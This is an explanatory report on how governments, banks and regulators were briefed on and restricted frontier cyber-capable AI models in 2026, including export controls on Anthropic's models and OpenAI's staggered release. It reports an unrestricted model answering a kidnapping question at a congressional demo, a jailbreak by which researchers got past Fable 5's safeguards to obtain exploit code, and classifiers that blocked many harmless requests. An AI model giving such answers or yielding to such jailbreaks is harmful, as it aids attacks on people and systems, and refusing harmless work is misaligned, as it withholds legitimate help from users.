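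Andrew Garbarino, the committee's Republican chairman, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called what he had seen "very scary" and said guardrails were needed. Andy Ogles, who chairs the cyber subcommittee, was struck that most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf" and said Congress was "light years behind".

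Members could type their own questions, which nobody is known to have done at OpenAI's preview in January 2025. This let them confirm for themselves that the safeguards were gone, but they could not tell from a fast, fluent answer whether the plan would work or whether it added much to what a search engine would find. The session was more persuasive about how easy such models are to obtain than about how much harm they make possible. The committee repeated the exercise at an exhibition in Washington on 1 September, where a congressional staff member called an unrestricted model's replies "a real wake-up call", according to NCITE (2026).

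Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* cites a committee aide who said staff met the two companies separately on 23 April. They discussed what the new models meant for critical infrastructure and a White House memo that accused China of copying American models on an "industrial scale". OpenAI, which was releasing its GPT-5.4-Cyber model in tiers, said it had held several other briefings for House and Senate committees that week, and one for the White House. Anthropic described its session as part of its regular contact with congressional staff.

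Garbarino said that such meetings help the committee identify risks and ensure that "Congress is asking the right questions". This is probably fair, since staff write hearing questions, draft bills and advise members, and so can use technical detail that a member might forget. Meeting the companies separately also let staff compare two accounts of the same problem. But the sessions were classified, so staff could not repeat the details in public, and the published accounts do not mention any test that staff could run themselves.

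In May, Anthropic executives gave the committee's members a live demonstration of Mythos finding and reasoning through software flaws. An aide said afterwards that the demonstration had reinforced the urgency of getting advanced models to federal agencies, including civilian cyber defenders. Members asked whether the Pentagon dispute was affecting the use of AI at agencies such as CISA, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). They also discussed water systems and local governments with few resources. Members may have known to ask about CISA from the staff briefing or from Axios, which had already published the story. CISA had full access within about a month. No published account links this to the committee's questions, and Cairncross had been negotiating over access since April.

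General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA, also gave a briefing on Mythos to Mark Warner and Tom Cotton, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Because the NSA was using the model, Rudd could in principle tell them where the agency's experience differed from Anthropic's description. Warner gave no details about the briefing.

### Did the briefings change policy?

The best evidence that a briefing changed someone's mind concerns Vance. In Paris in February 2025, the vice president warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. The Journal reported that a White House briefing on the latest models "played a role in sparking" his later concern, and that the call with the executives followed. TheWrap made the same link, but it adds little support because it was summarising other outlets' reports.

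The Journal did not say who gave that briefing. It could have been Anthropic, an intelligence agency or White House staff, and in the last two cases officials may have examined the company's account before it reached Vance. If the call took place a week before the release, as CNBC reported, Vance could not have been reacting to Anthropic's published figures. If it came later in April, he would also have had time to read the news coverage and to hear from Bessent, who met the heads of large banks about Mythos on the day of the announcement.

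The White House then took steps it had avoided for a year. It put Cairncross in charge of the response, asked Anthropic to delay giving Mythos to more organisations, and began to consider a formal review of new models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the approval of new drugs, which alarmed allies who favoured light regulation. Some administration officials and congressional aides thought the whole response was an overreaction. The executive order Trump signed in June was voluntary and much weaker than drug approval.

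Mythos was clearly important to this change, but the contribution of the private meetings is harder to judge. Anyone could read about the model after 7 April, and OpenAI soon had one with similar abilities. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times report, also attributed the change to growing public concern about AI in both parties and the departure of Sacks, who had led the hands-off approach. Sacks accepted that the cyber risk was real but did not consider it an "existential threat" as long as people used the tools to strengthen their defences.

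Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites a list of the many officials who shaped the first response, including Cairncross, Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and several White House aides. There is no public record of what each of them had heard from Anthropic.

The 17 April meeting may have mattered most because it put Amodei in contact with Wiles. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* later described Wiles as the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler", who for eight months coordinated the departments and agencies working on the subject. Amodei had therefore explained Mythos in person to the official who would run much of the policy. That policy was still unsettled in September, when senior officials were meeting almost daily to work out what guardrails to adopt, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to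 Sway Trump on AI* (2026).

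## April 2026: Finance officials call in the banks

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell held an urgent private meeting with the heads of some of America's largest banks. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) is the American central bank and also supervises banks. Anthropic had briefed officials about its own work, and at this meeting officials passed a warning on to the companies that would have to act on it.

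### The meeting at the Treasury

The bankers were already in Washington for a board meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the biggest lenders, according to OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic's Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks*. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) named the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs as attendees. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not come, but his bank was one of Anthropic's launch partners and so probably needed the warning least.

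Regulators class all the invited banks as systemically important, meaning that the failure of one could damage the whole financial system. Some of Bloomberg's sources thought Powell's presence showed that the meeting was about this kind of risk, not the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

Accounts of the message differ slightly. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) cites a Reuters source who said the aim was to make sure banks knew about the risks of Mythos and similar models and were defending their systems. Ten days after the meeting, Bloomberg reported that Bessent and Powell had also urged the banks to use Mythos to find their own weaknesses. This advice was much more practical, but a bank could follow it only if Anthropic gave it the model.

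Neither outlet mentions a demonstration or anyone from Anthropic being in the room. The Treasury was still seeking access to the model on 17 April, so Bessent was probably relaying what Anthropic and other officials had said about it rather than results from his own department's tests.

### Why finance officials acted first

*Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Bessent took up the subject of AI after warnings about the Fed's payment rails, the systems that move money between banks. Advanced models had made banks more afraid of an outage that would stop them from sending payments.

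Research from before Mythos shows why such an outage could spread. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) models an attack on the network through which American banks pay each other. If an attack impaired any one of the five most active banks, it would affect 38% of the network on average. Banks unsure what was happening might also hoard cash, which would stop payments that the attack itself had not disrupted.

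An attacker can disrupt banks without breaking into one. Kotidis (2023) studied an attack, lasting several days, on a technology supplier that ran core services for banks. The supplier took its computers offline to limit the damage, and some of its customers then had to use slower manual methods to send payments through Fedwire, the Fed's payment system. Banks that did not use the supplier carried on as normal. An attack on a more widely used supplier would leave fewer banks unaffected.

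Many banks also run old software, some of which its maker no longer issues security fixes for. And banks depend on customers' confidence more than most businesses do, so a rush of withdrawals could cause a crisis without any hacking. In July, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, warned that large cyber disruptions could set off runs on companies or countries that people saw as less secure, Canepa reported for Reuters.

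### From a discovered flaw to a patched bank

Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in a database program that many banks use. Whoever is running the model tells the program's maker, which usually has 90 days to write a fix, or patch, before the flaw becomes public. Once the patch is out, each bank has to find which of its machines run the program, test that the patch does not break anything, and install it. If a supplier runs the machines, the bank has to wait for the supplier to do this.

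Attackers can study a newly released patch to see what it repairs, then attack anyone who has not yet installed it. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the supervisory arm of the European Central Bank (ECB), said Mythos could turn patches into attacks within hours, a process that used to take weeks, according to The Star's *ECB hosts online meeting on AI cybersecurity challenge* (2026). In *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes Dimon as saying people once had "a week or two" to install a patch, but now "it's got to be like minutes".

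Few banks can work at that speed, partly because an untested patch can cause an outage. According to the ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), banks may have to choose between staying exposed and cutting back their tests if too many critical patches arrive at once. In early May Amodei said that Anthropic had found tens of thousands of flaws and that software makers had fixed only a small fraction of them, so most of the patches were still to come.

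A bank can use a general warning to prepare for patches, though the warning won't make them arrive sooner or let the bank repair flaws it hasn't been told about. It can list the software it runs, move staff onto repairs, take old machines off the internet and agree with suppliers how quickly they will install fixes. A bank that started this in April could save days or weeks later, when attackers might need only hours. It could take the same steps after a public warning, since none of them depends on secret information.

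A bank that has the model saves time earlier in the process, because it can search the code it wrote and fix what it finds without waiting for a supplier. By mid-May, large American banks were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos had flagged, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

### The Canadian and British meetings

Canadian officials and bankers met on 10 April, three days after the Treasury meeting. They met through the existing Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group, which the central bank leads. The Bank of Canada's *Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group* describes the group's work as running crisis simulations and coordinating the response to serious disruptions. Members include the six largest banks, the owner of the Toronto Stock Exchange, the finance department and the bank regulator.

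According to The Star's *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk* (2026), a person familiar with the talks said executives shared information and were not dealing with an active or imminent threat. The finance minister's spokesperson confirmed the meeting. The regulator said it had no short-term plans to change its guidelines but would keep sharing information about threats and defences in coordination with the national cyber centre.

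British authorities moved more slowly. On 14 April Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, described the previous Friday as a day when "you wake up to find that Anthropic may have found a way" to crack open the world of cyber risk (Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026)). That Friday was three days after Anthropic's announcement and one day after news of the American meeting broke. Bailey may therefore have learned about Mythos from the press.

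Britain also had a standing body, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG). The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days* lists its members as the heads of the eight largest banks, four companies that run financial infrastructure, two insurers, the Treasury, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The FCA regulates how financial firms behave. The NCSC is the government's technical authority on cyber security, so bankers could put technical questions to it at the group's meetings.

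CMORG discussed the new models on 22 April. In a statement that day, its co-chairs, the Bank of England and the trade body UK Finance, said the industry was "prepared for these developments" and encouraged firms to read recent guidance from the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), a global industry group (James, 2026). Most large British banks had not been able to try the model on their own systems, so it is hard to see how the co-chairs could have been sure of this preparedness.

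The FCA, Bank of England and Treasury took a more cautious tone in a joint statement to all regulated firms on 15 May. They said current models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do, and that firms that had spent too little on basic security would probably become more exposed. They told boards to learn about the risk, asked firms to repair flaws faster and check their suppliers, and pointed them to a CMORG webinar from the day before. The authorities stressed that they were reinforcing existing messages and not introducing new expectations.

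### The IMF, the Financial Stability Board and the ECB

Finance ministers and central bankers met in Washington in mid-April for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They discussed Mythos a good deal on the sidelines, but Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, said nobody yet knew its full implications, according to Lord (2026). Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called the model a "test case" for how governments respond to new technology.

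Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial rules among the G20 economies. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported on 18 May that Anthropic was to brief the FSB's member finance ministries and central banks, at Bailey's request, on weaknesses Mythos had found in the financial system. This would have let countries without access to the model question its developer directly. There is no public account of what Anthropic told them.

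The ECB held a virtual roundtable on 12 May with the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a trade body. On 26 May it hosted an online event for the banks it supervises. Claudia Buch (2026), the head of its supervisory arm, later told a member of the European Parliament that the event was meant to raise awareness and share good practices.

| Session | Who called it | What became public |
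|---|---|---|
| US Treasury, 7 April | Bessent and Powell | A leak two days later, then confirmation by a White House adviser |
| Canada, 10 April | A standing group led by the central bank | Confirmation by the finance ministry and the regulator's position |
| Britain, 22 April | A standing group led by the central bank and UK Finance | A statement the same day, later a webinar and guidance |
| ECB, 26 May | The supervisor | Elderson's remarks, later a letter with a deadline |

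At the European roundtable, ECB staff offered to consider relaxing some routine requirements so that banks could concentrate on urgent repairs. AFME welcomed the idea in *Frontier AI* (2026), a letter to the ECB. The ECB followed through in July, postponing a yearly questionnaire on banks' technology risks from September to the following February. It announced the delay in Buch's *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), a letter that also gave bank chiefs until 31 October to submit plans for faster patching, better monitoring and checks on suppliers. The ECB will compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks.

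Bailey called the ECB's warning "sensible" but preferred to have banks and officials "getting in a room" to share what they knew about vulnerabilities. Canepa reported that Fed official Michelle Bowman argued on the same day for lighter supervision of low-risk uses of AI. Bailey's approach lets banks admit problems without fear of an immediate penalty. The ECB's approach gives supervisors a written plan from every large bank, so they can later check whether the bank did what it promised.

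### Who had the model

By the time of the Canadian meeting, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Bank of America were testing Mythos. Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe said in mid-April that British financial institutions would get it "in the next week" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week*, 2026). Three months later, only a very small number of banks in Britain had it, mainly the local arms of American lenders, according to a government AI adviser whose remarks Euronext published. By then the US government had restricted who could receive the model.

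Euro area banks still had no access to Mythos on 7 July. The Next Web's *The ECB is convening banks to fix the cybersecurity flaws* reported that euro area finance ministers had demanded it. The 111 banks the ECB supervised included a subsidiary of JPMorgan, which was using Mythos while its European competitors could not. Elderson told the banks without access that this was "not an excuse for inaction". That was fair, since much of the preparation did not require the model, but they still could not use it to search their own code.

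OpenAI partly filled the gap by offering its GPT-5.5 Cyber system to nine leading British banks, having already given GPT-5.5 to several Japanese institutions, according to Retail Banker International. Lichtenberg notes that GPT-5.5 had done almost as well as Mythos at carrying out a complete attack in British government tests.

The UK AI Security Institute had tested Mythos, but it is unclear whether the Bank of England, the Bank of Canada or the ECB ever tried the model themselves.

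The ESRB objected that limiting a model to certain countries or types of institution would fragment Europe's financial market. It also worried about smaller firms, which face many of the same fixed costs as large ones but have fewer specialists. Since banks depend on one another, the least protected ones could endanger the rest. By this argument, officials who invited only the largest banks were protecting the most important institutions but may have left out those that are easiest to attack.

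### The leak and the people outside the room

News of the Treasury meeting broke on Thursday 9 April, two days after it took place. On Friday Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News. He said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out", although the company had presented the restriction as its own decision.

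The leak does not seem to have done much damage. It revealed a general warning and a guest list, but no unpatched flaw. Anthropic had already published an example in which a hacker's website could read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Neither the Bloomberg nor the Reuters report mentions customers withdrawing money.

On 3 May a Fox interviewer asked Bessent whether Americans should worry about AI hacking into their bank accounts, and he answered, "You should." His answer was more alarming than anything in the leaked accounts, and it included no advice for customers. PYMNTS's *Bessent Warns of Threat of AI-Powered Bank Account Hacks* noted that he did not mention any specific measures by banks or the government.

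Secrecy would be easier to justify if the bank chiefs discussed their own banks' security weaknesses, because a bank known for poor security might attract hackers and suffer a run. No published account says whether they did. The Canadian and British authorities also kept their discussions private, but they acknowledged them and told the public some of what they were doing in response.

Smaller American banks and companies in other industries could read Anthropic's announcement on the day of the meeting, but they could not know that the Treasury and the Fed thought it serious enough to summon bank chiefs at short notice. Some heard this from their lawyers, while small banks without such advisers had to rely on the news. On 15 April, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) described the private meeting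 and said Mythos posed risks "for all companies".

More detailed public guidance followed over the next few months, much of it from outside the United States. The ECB's July letter lists advice from the British, Canadian, Australian and Singaporean governments, and papers from FS-ISAC and CMORG, that a bank in any country can use. The ESRB disclosed in July that it had raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. In August, Bailey warned in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) that frontier AI could undermine confidence across the financial system, and asked authorities to support safe releases.

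Worries about AI from both parties dominated Bessent's public hearing before the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September, according to Williams (2026), in *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing*.

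## June 2026: Private talks that limited two companies' releases

In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI within two weeks of each other. It ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using two models it had already released, and it asked OpenAI to launch its next models with a short list of approved customers. Officials and the companies settled the terms in private. The government had just announced a voluntary process for such cases but had not yet set it up.

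### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June, President Trump signed the order describing that process. Its section on frontier models covers only cyber ability, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

The White House text gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified test and set a threshold on it. A company can ask whether a model it is developing reaches that threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. Agencies are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the text does not specify how much a company will learn about why its model qualified.

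The government gets access to a covered model for up to 30 days, ending when the first trusted partners get it. The public may have to wait much longer, since the order doesn't limit the time between the release to partners and the release to the public.

The confidentiality terms are to cover nondisclosure, intellectual property, hacking, leaks by government insiders and what agencies may do with the model. Most of these terms protect the company, though a nondisclosure rule could also stop testers from telling the public about a problem.

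The company and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order states the purpose of this choice, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but does not set criteria or specify what happens if the two sides disagree about a partner.

The order's promise not to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" only stops agencies from using the order itself to demand a licence. A later clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, so an agency could still look to those laws for the authority to demand one. Another clause prevents companies from suing to enforce the order.

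The 60 days ran until 1 August, as Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) note in their client summary. Officials finished the framework after that date. In June they had neither a threshold nor an agreed way to choose partners.

### The cancelled signing

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the ceremony, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way. Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of" the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

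David Sacks, by then no longer the White House's AI adviser, had called Trump to pass on an industry worry that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) cited sources who thought the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Politico offered another explanation, that some leading chief executives could not come and would have sent junior colleagues.

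A leaked draft, available in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, gave the government up to 90 days with a model. The signed order cut this to 30 days but is otherwise nearly identical, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). The cut matters because models come out so quickly. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, had noted that companies once released six models in three months, so under the draft CAISI could have had all six waiting at once.

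Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the benefits of even the 90-day version outweighed its drawbacks. They warned that without an order, the government would get access through back channels, on terms it set case by case. They quoted Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who called this "opaque and essentially lawless". Trump signed the order a week after their article, but the events of the next month looked a lot like what they had warned about.

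### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 was for the public. Fable 5 relied heavily on classifiers, which Anthropic had set strictly enough, as a safety margin, that they also blocked many harmless requests.

Before the launch, American and British government testers, private testers and the company's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to get past these safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had also approved the release, a person close to the company said, according to the Miami Herald.

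Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House.

Accounts differ on what happened in the talks that followed. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic told officials the technique was simple, worked on other models and did not reveal a flaw in the safeguards. Sacks claimed that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) presents both versions and calls the facts "murky".

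At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to let any foreign national anywhere in the world use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a copy of the letter that Bloomberg saw and News Times (2026) described. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

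### A new use of export law

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of sensitive technology. It usually does so through published rules, but it can also send one company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation covering items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

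Using a model over the internet may not be an export. When a customer in France sends Fable 5 a question, the model stays on a server and the customer receives only the answer. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software does not count as an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

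Rozenshtein nevertheless found the government's position plausible. Export law covers information needed to use controlled items, and attack code that a model writes might qualify. This would justify blocking certain answers, but a ban on all foreign use would need proof that Anthropic's filters could not block them. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog raised a similar problem, noting that the letter named the two models but did not mention any particular output.

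Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking skills gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. It found no precedent for a licence requirement that covered all foreigners regardless of country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

The ban was also poorly matched to the reported danger. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak as a foreign one, and would have kept access under the order if Anthropic had been able to tell American users from foreign ones. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from working with the models, though some of them may have been needed to repair the safeguards.

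### The evidence against Fable 5

Anthropic repeated the tasks in Amazon's report with other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

This is good evidence that the work in the report did not require Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but anyone who had the report could repeat the comparison, since the other models were available. Anthropic had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. She thought the researchers had asked questions that any defender would ask.

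The comparison does not show what else the technique might have unlocked. Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable, which goes well beyond finding minor flaws. Officials may have had evidence for this that Anthropic had not seen, since the company wrote on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic's first account was also incomplete. It mentioned that minor, previously known flaws had been found, but it did not mention the exploit code until the post of 30 June.

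### How the controls ended

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the exemption covered roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5 therefore became available again before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. That makes sense if officials were mainly worried about unknown users, since they could vet the organisations receiving Mythos 5 but not the public using Fable 5.

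Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter to Anthropic, which said a licence was "no longer required". Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI already thought so on 12 June, it is hard to see why its parent department needed a worldwide ban for one narrow jailbreak.

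In the same post, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. It also promised to show officials its reports on misuse before publishing them. Some of these promises extended nearly two years of work with the government, and Anthropic did not describe them as a condition of getting its models back.

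### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI spent about a month previewing GPT-5.6 to the government, and Sam Altman discussed it at the White House in early June. The company expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer and limit the first group to about 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

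The request for a limited release came from two White House offices, the national cyber director's and the one for science and technology policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI complied on 26 June, limiting all three versions of the model: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explained that the company was starting with partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds milder than approval. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported OpenAI's fuller description, in which the company proposed names, the government gave feedback, and the first users were those the government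 had approved.

CAISI kept testing the model during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a full release. A White House official disputed the phrase. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

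OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. That day Altman told CNBC that the company had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, but he did not say what the changes were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). Quartz (2026) names the officials as Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Altman said the government ran tests and raised problems for OpenAI to fix (PYMNTS, 2026, *OpenAI Debuts New Model Following Input From US Government*).

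| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Required a licence for foreign users, three days after release | Asked for a limited launch, before release |
| Who acted | The commerce secretary, under export law | Two White House offices, by request |
| Who could use the model | No customers for two weeks, then about 100 organisations for Mythos 5 | About 20 approved companies at first |
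| What the company changed | A new classifier and closer work with government testers | "Many changes", which Altman did not describe |
| Public access | Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days | 9 July, after 13 days |

### Why OpenAI could hardly refuse

OpenAI called its decision voluntary, and legally it probably was. No published order required the company to limit GPT-5.6, and the executive order had ruled out a licence. But officials made their request less than two weeks after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, while Fable 5 was still switched off.

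Export law made refusal risky, so companies could not treat the process as entirely optional. Lutnick had shown that the Commerce Department could stop a model in an afternoon. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the letter had not gone through the interdepartmental review that export licence applications receive, according to S&P Global (2026). Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

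Government contracts added to the pressure. The Pentagon had already cut Anthropic off for refusing to allow use for "all lawful purposes", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the decision had been right. OpenAI also had government business to protect. Published accounts of the GPT-5.6 talks mention no threat to its contracts, but the company had seen that a dispute with one department could spread beyond it.

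OpenAI also had commercial reasons not to refuse. Anthropic's newest models were unavailable for more than two weeks, after it had released one of them to what it called hundreds of millions of people. By launching with 20 customers, OpenAI could keep testing, earn some revenue and expect a full release soon. It described the limited preview as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", and broader release did follow within weeks. If OpenAI had refused and the government had then blocked the model, a court might have ruled for OpenAI, but even a quick lawsuit could easily have taken longer than 13 days.

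The White House official's denial was therefore correct about the law but left out most of what a company would consider. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the government had approved Fable 5 before its release. If officials did approve it, their approval protected Anthropic for only three days.

### The security case and its critics

The administration worried that criminals and hostile governments would use the new models to break into computer systems. A staggered release would let American intelligence agencies look for threats first, as TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) explains. The timing matters because people keep any exploits they have written with a model even if the company later withdraws it.

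OpenAI's results gave officials some reason for caution. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public, and used about a third as much output. In a preview report on the model's safety, OpenAI rated all three versions "High" in cybersecurity on its own scale, so there was a case for limiting the cheaper ones too.

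Other results were more reassuring. Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack in Firefox and in Chromium, the software Chrome is based on, but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below "Critical", the highest level. OpenAI had also used the equivalent of 700,000 hours on a single A100 graphics chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. None of this showed that a public release would be safe, and OpenAI cited the remaining uncertainty as a reason for a phased release.

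OpenAI objected to making the arrangement permanent. It wrote that government control of access should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, foreign partners and people who defend computer systems. Over 13 days that harm was probably small. It would be much greater if every new model went first to a government-approved list of firms, because those firms would always be able to repair their systems first. Banks in Europe already had this problem with Mythos.

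Other critics were more concerned that nobody knew the rules. Ball, quoted by Roytburg and Nolan, complained that the country now had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime". A company that does not know the criteria can't tell beforehand whether its model will pass, and one that fails has no appeal. Officials could also favour companies they like. Anthropic had particular reason to fear this because it was still fighting the Pentagon in court. However, the request to OpenAI suggests that officials were not simply punishing one firm.

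Most of these critics accepted some government role. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with protection against favouritism. Anthropic repeated the point in its 12 June statement, asking for a process set out in statute. Kessler expected more rules on model releases, but told the House committee that more regulation would not necessarily improve national security.

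This seems a weak defence of the June decisions. Officials had to act before the framework was ready, and they could not publish a jailbreak that still worked. But they could have published the standard they were applying and given Anthropic the evidence in writing without helping an attacker.

### What the public could find out

Just Security noted at the time that the government had not published its order to Anthropic, its reasons or its legal basis. Anthropic disclosed the order on the day it arrived, and the press reported the wording of the letter. Without the company's statement, customers would have had no explanation for losing access to two models on a Friday evening.

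Congress did not know much more. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic, whether officials had given the company a chance to fix the problem, whether other models had the same ability, and who could restore access and by what criteria. Some questions were about dates and meetings, which had no obvious need for secrecy. The members offered to attend a classified session for the rest.

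At the July hearing, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. BIS had issued the order, but according to Anthropic, CAISI admired the safeguards. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies.

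OpenAI published a long safety report before the full release, but the government published little. OpenAI did not name the 20 or so organisations or say what kinds they were, so outsiders could not tell whether officials had chosen hospitals and power companies or large technology firms. The selection criteria were also unclear.

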